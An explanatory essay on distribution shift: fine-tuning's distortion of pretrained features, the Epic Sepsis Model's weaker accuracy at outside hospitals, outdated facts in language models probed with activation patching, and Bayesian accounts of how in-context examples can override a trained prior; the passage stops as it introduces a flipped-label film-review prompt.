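Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, which means they continue training all its layers on a new task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared this with training only a new readout, on ten pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. On data like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and training only the readout averaged 83%. On the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59% and training only the readout averaged 66%. Neither method used labels from the shifted data.

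For example, suppose a network has a single activation, a = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its output is v × a. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, the readout weight v also starts at 1, and x₂ is 0 in every new training example.

If only v can change, training raises it to 2, and the network is right for every input. In fine-tuning, v and b₁ rise together to about 1.41, where their product is 2. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The network is still right on that data, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it returns 1.41 instead of 2.

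Refitting can't fully repair this network, because inputs that vary in x₁ need v to be 1.41 and inputs that vary in x₂ need it to be 2. The fault is now in the representation, which scales familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they confirmed in real networks that fine-tuning changed activations more for familiar data than for shifted data. Stopping training early did not solve the problem.

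The remedy was to train the readout first and then fine-tune the whole model. The readout then starts close to a good solution, so the earlier layers change 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was also higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

Fine-tuning did better than training only the readout when the pretrained representation was weaker or the shift was small. It also helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 73.1% with an unmodified ImageNet representation and 88.3% when they fine-tuned it before refitting the readout. One likely reason is that their test images contained the same kinds of faces as the training images in different proportions, whereas Kumar and colleagues' theory concerns inputs that vary in ways the training data did not.

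### A deployed case: the Epic Sepsis Model

Alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, more than doubled when COVID-19 reached American hospitals. The model's first version, released in 2018, used logistic regression, which multiplies items from a patient's record by fixed weights and adds the results. This version therefore had a readout, but it used items its developers chose in place of a learned representation.

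*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

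The gap between Epic's figures and the University of Michigan's doesn't show whether the data shifted or the model was weak from the start, because the two teams measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, which are probably the easiest to get right. The figures might therefore have differed even on identical patients.

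An editorial published with the study favoured a shift as the explanation, arguing that a model that succeeds in one setting or period may not suit another, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A direct test would run the model on patients from the hospitals where Epic developed it, using Michigan's definition of sepsis. An AUC near 0.63 would suggest that the model had always been weak, and one near 0.8 would suggest a shift.

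Later evaluations found that the first version's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUC, so the mix of patients is a more likely cause. But patients with cancer or several illnesses may simply be harder to assess.

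*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the first version of the model with its 2022 successor on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using one definition of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. The patients' records therefore contained useful information that the first version had missed or weighted badly, so difficult patients can't fully explain its low AUCs.

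The comparison still doesn't identify the fault, because several things changed at once. The second version combines many decision trees, which can capture interactions that a weighted sum misses. It also addressed earlier concerns about the method. Wong and colleagues suggest that one weakness of the first version was its use of antibiotics as a predictor, because an antibiotic order often means that a clinician already suspects an infection. Such an order can predict sepsis without giving staff any earlier warning. Each health system had also adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The original failure would point to a shift if this adjustment produced a large gain, or to a weak first version if the new design did. None of the four health systems tested the new version without the adjustment.

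Even the adjusted model needed a different alert threshold at each site. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 0-to-100 scale, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis. The results also leave out many early cases. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score at that stage.

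The reported accuracy may also be too high, because an alert can prompt a clinician to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

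## When a language model gives an outdated answer, is the newer fact missing?

Refitting a classifier's readout can show that its activations already contained the information it needed. Similarly, a language model that names a former prime minister as the current one may also have the newer name in its weights. If it does, rewording the question may be enough to correct the answer.

### How one set of weights comes to hold two answers

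Pretraining text covers many years, so it may include both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers". Training usually ignores each document's date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) argued in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that this can lead to averaging, in which the model spreads its probability over several answers, with low confidence in each.

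For example, suppose 900 training sentences name a company's former chief executive and 100 name her successor, and nothing else in the sentences indicates their date. A model predicting the name does best, on average, by giving the former chief executive a probability of 90% and her successor 10%. The model's pretraining preference (the answer it favours before the prompt gives evidence for another) is then the outdated name, although its weights also contain the newer one.

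For superseded facts, this frequency explanation is still a hypothesis. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a set of questions about changing and disputed facts, assumes that repetition strengthens a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, but frequent facts may be easier to learn for other reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It trained models further on 40 sentences per person and varied how much those sentences exposed them to an association. More exposure strengthened the association in all nine training runs, although the effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. The experiment did not test older facts against newer ones.

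Which fact a model gives may also depend on when the fact appears in training and how the text is written. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a billion-weight model every 20,000 training steps and found that frequency alone did not explain which facts it learned and forgot. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts contradict each other, models favour formal texts with few spelling errors. A model might therefore give an outdated name from an encyclopaedia instead of a newer one from forum posts, even if the posts are more numerous. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models on the same superseded facts while varying the ratio of old to new sentences, their style and their order.

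Frequency also doesn't always favour the older fact. Dhingra and colleagues note that recent documents outnumber old ones in web collections. If an office changed hands ten years before the knowledge cutoff, the newer name may well appear more often. The older name should have its greatest advantage when the change came shortly before the cutoff.

### Training with dates attached

If averaging occurs because training text lacks dates, adding dates should reduce it. To test this, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each tied to a year between 2010 and 2020. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

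They then continued training T5, a Google language model with 737 million weights in this version, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One copy received the sentences without dates, and another received them with a prefix such as "year: 2014". On TempLAMA statements from those years, the undated copy scored 28.1 on F1 and the dated copy 29.6. The gain is small given that the undated copy also did not receive the year of the test statement. Over the whole test period, the prefix gave no benefit in a version with 110 million weights and added 2.1 points in one with 11 billion.

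The undated copy named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, after Jerome Powell had replaced her. But it also named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years too early. Dhingra and colleagues observed that it often gave the more common or newsworthy answer, whatever the year. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model tended to give prominent names, which are sometimes outdated, rather than old names as such.

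No copy could predict changes that happened after its training data ended. A date can help a model choose among the answers already in its weights, but it can't add a new one.

### Separating a missing fact from an unfavoured one

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, dated from 2010 to 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They automatically kept only changes where the previous holder had served at least 180 days and the handover was within 60 days of the end of that term. They also selected 200 records for people to check, but had not finished that audit when they published.

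They tested four open models: two sizes of Qwen-2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no further training to act as assistants. For each record they compared two prompts, such as "Who is the head of state of France?" and "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?", with a year from the newer holder's term. They did not ask the model to write an answer. They computed a score for each of the two names, the average logarithm of the probability per token:

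score(name | prompt) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the name),

where n is the number of tokens in the name.

Their definition of a conflict has two parts:

1. score(older name | undated question) > score(newer name | undated question)
2. score(newer name | dated question) > score(older name | dated question)

The outdated and newer answers both come from the weights, so this differs from a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the weights. The second part of the formal definition requires a large margin, but the counts include cases with any margin.

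A model that has learned neither name could meet both conditions by chance. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept a record only if the newer name scored at least −3 on the dated question, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5% per token. This filter is loose because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first. If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.1% and each of the next two 90%, the name scores about −2.4 and the record passes. The filter also doesn't compare the newer name with the names of people who never held the office.

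| Model | Older name preferred, all records | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among those | Number of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 101 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 248 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 481 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 596 |

The smallest model preferred the older name in about 4,600 records, but only 101 of these (2%) were conflicts. For Llama, the share was about 13%. In the rest, either the newer name failed the filter or the model still preferred the older name when the question included a date. Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that the newer fact is present but not preferred therefore applies to a small minority of the outdated preferences they found.

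Results for the full set of records suggest that the models had not learned many of these facts. With the date in the question, they preferred the newer name in 47.5% to 50.5% of records, which is close to chance. In the smallest model, adding the date switched 2.4% of records from the older name to the newer one and about 1.9% the other way, so some of its conflicts may be noise. In Llama, the figures were 7.3% and about 2.8%, which is better evidence that the date helped retrieve newer facts the model had learned.

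Conflicts were most common for heads of state, whose names appear in far more text than those of most football coaches. In the three larger models, conflicts were also most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. The newer names from those years had had time to appear in the training text, but not to become more common than the older ones. The frequency explanation predicts this pattern, but Hossain and colleagues did not measure how often each name appeared in the training data.

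Only six records were conflicts in all four models, so a list of problem facts from one model would be of little use for another. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38. Mistral and Llama each had more conflicts before filtering than the Qwen models, and both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, so the larger conflict counts are enough to explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues tentatively link it to similarly recent training data in Mistral and Llama.

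### What a date in the prompt recovers

Hossain and colleagues next tested methods for making the models prefer the newer name in the conflicts that passed the filter. The table shows how often each method succeeded. The methods in the last three columns change the model's activations.

| Model | "In [year]:" before the question | Instruction to give the current fact | Activation patching, best layer | Edit along the date direction | Edit along a random direction |
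|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 42% | 72% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 15% | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 19% | 82% | 38% | 31% |

Putting "In 2013:" before the undated question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of conflicts. A record counted as a conflict only if another dated phrase, "As of 2013", had already produced the newer name, so this result mainly shows how well the effect carries over from one wording to another. It did not carry over in the remaining 19% to 39%, which suggests that some of the preferences were weak.

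An instruction to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact" worked much less well, and least well in Mistral and Llama. One likely reason is that it doesn't name a year. Writers in 2009 and 2013 both used "current" for whoever was president at the time, so the word doesn't reliably indicate which name is the right answer.

Hossain and colleagues also chose each year to fall within the newer holder's term. A person or application that doesn't know when that term began would more likely supply today's date. That date may be well past the model's knowledge cutoff, so little of its training text may mention it.

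### Activation patching

Prompts alone can't show where in the model the date has its effect. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. For a single conflict, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the undated question and confirm that it prefers the older name.
2. Run it on the dated question and save the activations at the last token of the prompt, after a chosen layer.
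3. Run the undated question again, but replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and check which name now has the higher score.

The researchers repeat this copying for every layer to find which layers' activations carry enough of the date's effect to change the answer.

At the most effective layer, patching flipped 72% to 85% of answers. Six neighbouring layers in each Qwen model, nine in Llama and 14 in Mistral worked almost as well. All were in the upper part of the network, and patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of layers.

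The high flip rates are less informative than they look. In Llama, the flip rate was highest at the last layer, whose activations go almost directly to the readout. Copying them from the dated run therefore largely reproduces that run's answer, which favours the newer name by definition. The low rates in earlier layers are better evidence, and suggest that the date affects the last token's activations only in later layers, although earlier layers may hold information about the date at other tokens.

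Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained four small models further on biographies of fictional people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. They trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person. In both copies, confidence in an answer rose through the middle layers. In the last few layers, it fell in the copy trained on contradictory biographies and kept rising in the other.

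Pham and colleagues then patched activations from the second copy into the first. At the best layer for each model, this changed 21% to 67% of answers about fictional people, but only 14% to 43% of answers about real subjects from *DYNAMICQA*. They had created the contradictions, even those about real subjects, by adding altered facts to the training text. The experiment shows that one model can learn two incompatible facts, which then compete in its final layers. It doesn't explain why a model would answer with the older of two facts, since neither fact here was older.

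### Moving the activations in one direction

Patching replaces all the activations at one token, so it can't show which part of the change matters. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a single direction was enough. The difference between a layer's activations in two runs is a direction in which they can move. For each conflict they subtracted the undated question's activations from the dated question's, then averaged the differences for each type of office:

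Δ = average of (activations with the date − activations without it).

They added this average to the activations of an undated question,

edited activations = original activations + α × Δ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. Any large disturbance might flip a close preference, so they also tested a random direction of the same size.

The date direction flipped 29% to 62% of answers, while the random direction flipped 18% to 31%. The difference was 26 and 44 percentage points in the two Qwen models, which is good evidence that the direction itself mattered there. It was only 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. A random direction is a weak control, because it may mostly change activations in ways unrelated to names. A stronger control would be the average change caused by an unrelated phrase, such as "On a rainy day:".

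The edit's success at a layer also doesn't show that the preference arises there. When Hossain and colleagues applied the same direction in an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, it flipped 41% to 46% of answers. In Mistral and Llama, this was more than it flipped at the layer they had chosen based on patching results.

The edit is a worse remedy than adding a date to the prompt. On held-out records without a conflict, the edit changed which of the two names the model preferred in 15% to 21% of cases. In a separate comparison, the "In [year]:" prefix changed the preference in only 2% to 7% of cases.

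### Attention heads that respond to dates

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which relate tokens to one another in different ways. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that help a model recall what was true in a particular year. They studied three chat models, which are further trained to answer users. They removed parts of each model and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They found heads that mattered for statements such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" but not for timeless facts such as the number of sides of a triangle.

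They then switched off the one or two most important heads in each model. Scores on facts tied to a year fell from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen 1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3-mini. Scores on timeless facts changed by less than one percentage point. The models sometimes named someone who had held the office in a different year instead, which suggests that the heads help match a name to its date.

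The same heads also responded, though less strongly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't require a number in the prompt. Park and colleagues corrected some errors by copying a head's activation from a prompt the model answered correctly into one it answered incorrectly. In one example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev.

These heads are only part of the mechanism, since the models kept between 73% and 88% of their original scores on dated facts without them. But they may explain why adding a year helps more than asking for the current fact, because a head that relates a name to a year can do little if the prompt doesn't mention one. All of Park and colleagues' prompts referred to a time, so they did not test this directly.

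### Conflicts are hard to detect and to correct in written answers

Hossain and colleagues measured all their success rates on questions they already knew to be conflicts. In deployment, nobody knows in advance which questions are conflicts, so they trained a detector to recognise them from a model's activations on the undated question. They tested it on offices that were not in its training data. Its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. At their main threshold, it caught only 3% to 23% of conflicts. When they applied the edit only to the questions it flagged, the share of conflicts corrected fell from 32–54% to 3–8%.

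The corrections also largely disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. With the year in front of the question, they produced the newer name in only 1% to 15% of held-out conflicts. Qwen-2.5-7B produced it less often with the year (15%) than without it (21%). Often the models gave no name, as in one continuation that stated that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. A model can therefore score the newer of two names higher without including it in the answer a user sees.

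This may be partly a limitation of base models, which continue text and aren't trained to answer questions. Hossain and colleagues left out chat models because their additional training makes it harder to isolate what models learned in pretraining. The results can't be assumed to hold for chat models, because *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that training after pretraining changes how much models rely on memorised facts versus information in the prompt, and that this change differs between model families. A direct test would be to ask chat models the same questions with and without a date and count the names in their written answers.

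## In theory, when can examples in the prompt outweigh what training fixed?

Adding a year to a question helps only if the newer answer is already in the model's weights. When someone has redefined a category since training, the user has to supply the new rule, often through a few labelled examples. The number of examples needed should depend on how strongly training favoured the old rule and how clearly each example contradicts it.

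### Training as a prior and examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model treats examples as evidence about which familiar task it faces. In their account, every training document follows a hidden pattern, or "concept". A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model must work out which concept the document follows. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then names Marie Curie, the model infers the pattern in the same way and predicts "Polish".

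Training sets a prior, meaning a probability for each concept before the model has processed any examples. The examples then raise or lower these probabilities. For a new rule competing with an old one,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where the odds are those of the new rule against the old. LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of the i-th example, its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. The worked example of label shift used the same arithmetic to update a patient's odds of disease. The product assumes that the examples are independent once the rule is fixed, so five copies of one example don't count as five.

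As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has redefined which customer messages count as urgent, and training has left the new rule with odds of one in a million. Each example in the prompt has a label that the new rule would produce 95% of the time and the old rule 5% of the time, so it favours the new rule by 19 to 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of new rule to old | Probability of new rule |
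|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 6 | 47 | 98% |

After four examples, the new rule is still less likely than the old one, but after five it is about 2.5 times as likely. A tester who stopped at four might conclude that the model had ignored the examples, even though each example had shifted the odds by the same factor.

The strength of each example matters more than the size of the prior. If the new rule had a prior of one in a trillion, ten examples would be enough. But if each example favoured it by only 2 to 1, even the original one-in-a-million prior would take 20 examples to overcome. Adding messages that both rules label the same way changes nothing, because their likelihood ratio is 1. A message that still carries its old label cancels one that carries the new label. The most useful examples are therefore correctly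 labelled messages on which the two rules disagree.

If the new rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples in the prompt can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

In Xie and colleagues' theory, each join between examples in a prompt adds misleading evidence, because ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the model still reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if each example carries more evidence about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. The proof assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

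They tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed, as the theory predicts when a concept's prior is zero. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, although the product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order. The simple formula is therefore only an approximation, even for models trained on text built to fit the theory.

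### How varied training opens up new tasks

Training on only five concepts is very narrow, so the failure on new concepts might not be inherent to in-context learning. To test this, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example had eight numbers and an answer, their weighted sum plus some noise. A small transformer received up to 16 inputs from one task and had to predict the answer to each, using that input and the earlier examples with their answers.

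They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first is the exact Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks. It averages those tasks' weight lists, giving more influence to the lists that better fit the examples in the prompt. The second is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the examples while pulling them towards zero. It is the best predictor when any list of weights can occur, with large weights less common than small ones.

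With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Further training on the same tasks made the transformer more specialised if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but improved its performance on new tasks if the number was above it.

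This is surprising because training favors the first predictor, which has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. A transformer above the threshold loses a little of that accuracy and handles new tasks as a result. An exact Bayesian predictor limited to the training tasks would give every new task a prior of zero, which no examples in the prompt could overcome, but this limit does not apply to every trained transformer.

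The threshold also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. However, their new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they were unfamiliar but typical. A category redefined after a model's release may not be typical.

Goddard and colleagues tested transformers on tasks from a region they had left out of training. Each task was again a list of weights, this time ten, which can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training directions all lay within a chosen angle of a central direction, and the test directions ranged all the way to its opposite.

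When the training angle was below about 120°, the transformers were accurate inside the training region and inaccurate outside it. Above 120°, they were about equally accurate in every direction. Adding noise to the answers moved this transition to about 135°. A shortage of examples can't explain the failure at smaller angles, because the prompts contained about 50 examples, and without noise ten are normally enough to determine ten weights exactly.

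An angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, so the training region was broad. But the direction opposite its centre was still 60° from the nearest training task. The transition also stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that angle covers only 75% of directions. An exact Bayesian predictor with the same training region could at best choose the closest direction inside it. Transformers trained on angles as small as 45° already showed some ability outside their region.

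Both the number of training tasks and their spread mattered. Models trained on few tasks could fail on new ones even inside the training region. Training on many tasks from a small region gave good results only in that region, while training on many widely spread tasks gave good results everywhere. But with only a few examples in the prompt, the specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares, a standard method that uses the examples alone. Their strong prior is an advantage as long as new data resemble the training data.

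Goddard and colleagues also list shifts on which other researchers' transformers failed. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tested transformers on a relation between inputs and answers that differed from those in training, the models mostly failed to adapt, even after training on varied tasks. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the distribution of the inputs instead and also found failures. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the inputs in this second case weren't varied enough during training, so training that is varied in one respect may not prepare a model for changes in another.

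### Training on rare tasks

A task with a prior above zero can still be so rare in training that a model needs many examples to recognise it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studied heavy-tailed training distributions, which give unusual tasks more probability than a normal distribution does.

One of their theorems bounds how far an ideal Bayesian predictor's beliefs can be from the true task after T examples. The part of the bound that depends on the prior is proportional to log(1/prior probability) divided by T. This matches the worked example, where lowering the prior probability from one in a million to one in a trillion doubled the number of examples needed. If the prior probability is zero, the error does not shrink to zero.

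Under a normal distribution, that part of the limit grows with the square of a task's distance from the centre, so a task twice as far out may need four times as many examples. Under a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, it grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

Azizian and Hasan derive a drawback of heavy tails in a second theorem. A model trained on a limited number of tasks sees few tasks of each unusual kind, so it needs more training tasks to perform reliably on new ones. In their regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error when test tasks were close to the centre, and heavier tails gave lower error when test tasks were far from it. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

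Azizian and Hasan suggest that training on a text collection with a long tail of rare tasks might similarly help language models adapt, but make them generalise somewhat less well when data are limited. They did not test this on language models.

### What the robustness theorems assume and conclude

Other theorems cover the case where the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in training. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved a limit on a transformer's excess error, the squared error beyond what random noise makes unavoidable:

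excess error ≤ 4R × √((χ² + 1) × E) + 2B.

- R is a limit on the size of the true average answer.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much more common the tasks in use are than they were in training.
- E is the transformer's extra error on the training mix compared with the ideal Bayesian predictor.
- B is the error that the ideal predictor itself still makes on the tasks in use, given the examples in the prompt.

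For example, suppose one type of task made up 1 in 10,000 training tasks and now makes up all tasks in deployment, with nothing else changed. Then χ² + 1 is 10,000, and the first term, which scales with its square root, is 100 times as large as it would be without the shift. If the type never occurred in training, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Ma and colleagues also proved that a large enough transformer with enough training data can make E as small as desired. The first term then becomes negligible, and B determines how quickly the error falls as the prompt gets longer. For the regression problems they studied, B falls at the best possible rate for each level of difficulty, and even a method designed with full knowledge of the new mix could not improve on that rate. The model therefore needs fewer examples for easier tasks.

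These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The examples in the prompt must be drawn independently from the current task, and the transformer must have found the best possible fit to its training data, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The shift must also be a change in how often tasks appear, such as a rare task becoming common, so the theorem may not apply to a rule invented after training.

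Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, measured the shift with a Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This distance adds a term to their upper limit on the error. In their setting, the distance is finite even when the new tasks never occurred in training, and it is smaller when the new tasks are more like the training tasks. To use this distance, they assume that the predictor responds smoothly to small changes in the examples. A redefined category may break that assumption, since a small change in wording can reverse the correct label.

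Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, looked for a correction that doesn't change the model's weights. Attention temperature controls how sharply a model's attention concentrates on a few tokens. For a simplified attention layer performing linear regression, they derived the error under a shift and the temperature that minimises it. They assumed normally distributed data and very long prompts with equally large inputs. The formula also requires the averages and spreads of the new data, which someone deploying a model would have to estimate. They report that adjusting the temperature improved question answering by two older language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, when some of the examples in the prompt were noisy. This is only indirect evidence that the method would help with an outdated category, which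 is a different problem from noisy examples.

### Old examples left in the prompt

All these theorems assume that the examples in a prompt belong to one task, but a long conversation may contain examples of the old rule followed by examples of the new one. In the Bayesian formula for two fixed rules, an example counts the same wherever it appears. If ten examples of the old rule came first in the illustration above, the new rule would need 15 examples, instead of five, to overtake the old one.

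Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, measured this kind of interference in small transformers. They used linear and quadratic functions. For the quadratic ones, the model has to square the inputs before weighting them. Each prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic function and a new quadratic question. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of example counts and repeated the experiment with the order reversed.

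With no linear examples, error was almost always zero once the prompt contained more than two quadratic ones. The more linear examples came before the quadratic ones, the higher the error. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the one before, especially after a long run of linear examples. When there were few quadratic examples, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error. However, in the best-performing model, a small number of linear examples slightly reduced the error when there were very few quadratic ones. The effect was similar when quadratic examples came before linear ones.

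The order of training made a large difference. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the examples switched from linear to quadratic, while models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. The first group may not have been better at adapting, however, because it did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear. Ending training on quadratic functions seems to have biased these models toward quadratic functions and made them worse at linear ones.

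Rød and colleagues deliberately trained all the models on prompts without a switch. A model trained on prompts with switches might learn to discount examples from before a change. The experiment therefore shows that interference can arise when training lacks switches, but not that it's unavoidable. Rød and colleagues also caution against treating their figures as estimates for the largest language models.

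In a test of Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, Coleman and colleagues added more and more short stories to one prompt and asked questions about them. Accuracy fell from 100% with one story to about 75% with eight. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones kept accuracy stable. The test did not involve a redefined category, so it supports only the general point that earlier material left in a prompt can interfere. Still, removing outdated examples is an easy precaution, and in the Bayesian account it helps as much as adding the same number of equally strong new ones.

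### From regression to language models

In the regression experiments, researchers choose the training tasks and can count them. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can calculate whether a particular language model is above the threshold for a given kind of task. Raventós and colleagues think the moderate threshold in regression may mean that language models can learn many tasks unlike their training text, but this is an extrapolation.

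A prior of exactly zero is probably rare in language. Training text includes codes, games and invented definitions, so a rule that reassigns familiar labels may not be entirely new to a model. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by combining familiar meanings with general operations such as copying and reordering.

Regression prompts also contain only examples, whereas a language prompt can state the new rule. If a sentence such as "from today, a message is urgent only if it mentions a safety risk" would almost never appear unless the new rule applied, its likelihood ratio in favor of that rule could be very large. A single instruction might then have as much effect as many examples, provided the model can apply it.

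In another respect, language is harder than regression. A language model already strongly associates a message like "I need this today" with the label "urgent", while the numbers in a regression input have no such link to an answer. If the prompt redefines "urgent", the model has to find the new pattern and also set aside an association it learned from a great deal of text. Regression experiments mostly test whether a transformer can find the pattern in an unfamiliar task.

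Language models show some rough agreement with the theory. In a demonstration by Ma and colleagues, they could match academic subfields to their fields after two examples. They typically needed more than two for a rule that multiplied the alphabet position of a word's first letter by the word's number of letters and added one, so that "Cat" became 10. The Bayesian account predicts that a rarer rule needs more evidence, but the second rule may also have needed more examples because it takes more steps to carry out. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a condition every Bayesian learner must meet, so the five examples in the illustration are not a forecast of how many a real model would need.

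## Can examples in the prompt override a category learned in training?

If a company redefines "urgent" and puts relabelled messages in the prompt, the model will apply the new definition only if these examples override the one it learned in pretraining. Researchers usually study an extreme case, the flipped-label test, in which every example has the opposite of its usual label.

### How a flipped-label test works

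A flipped-label prompt for film reviews might contain these lines:

- Review: The acting was superb. Label: negative
- Review: Two hours of boredom. Label: positive
- Review: I smiled all the way home. Label:

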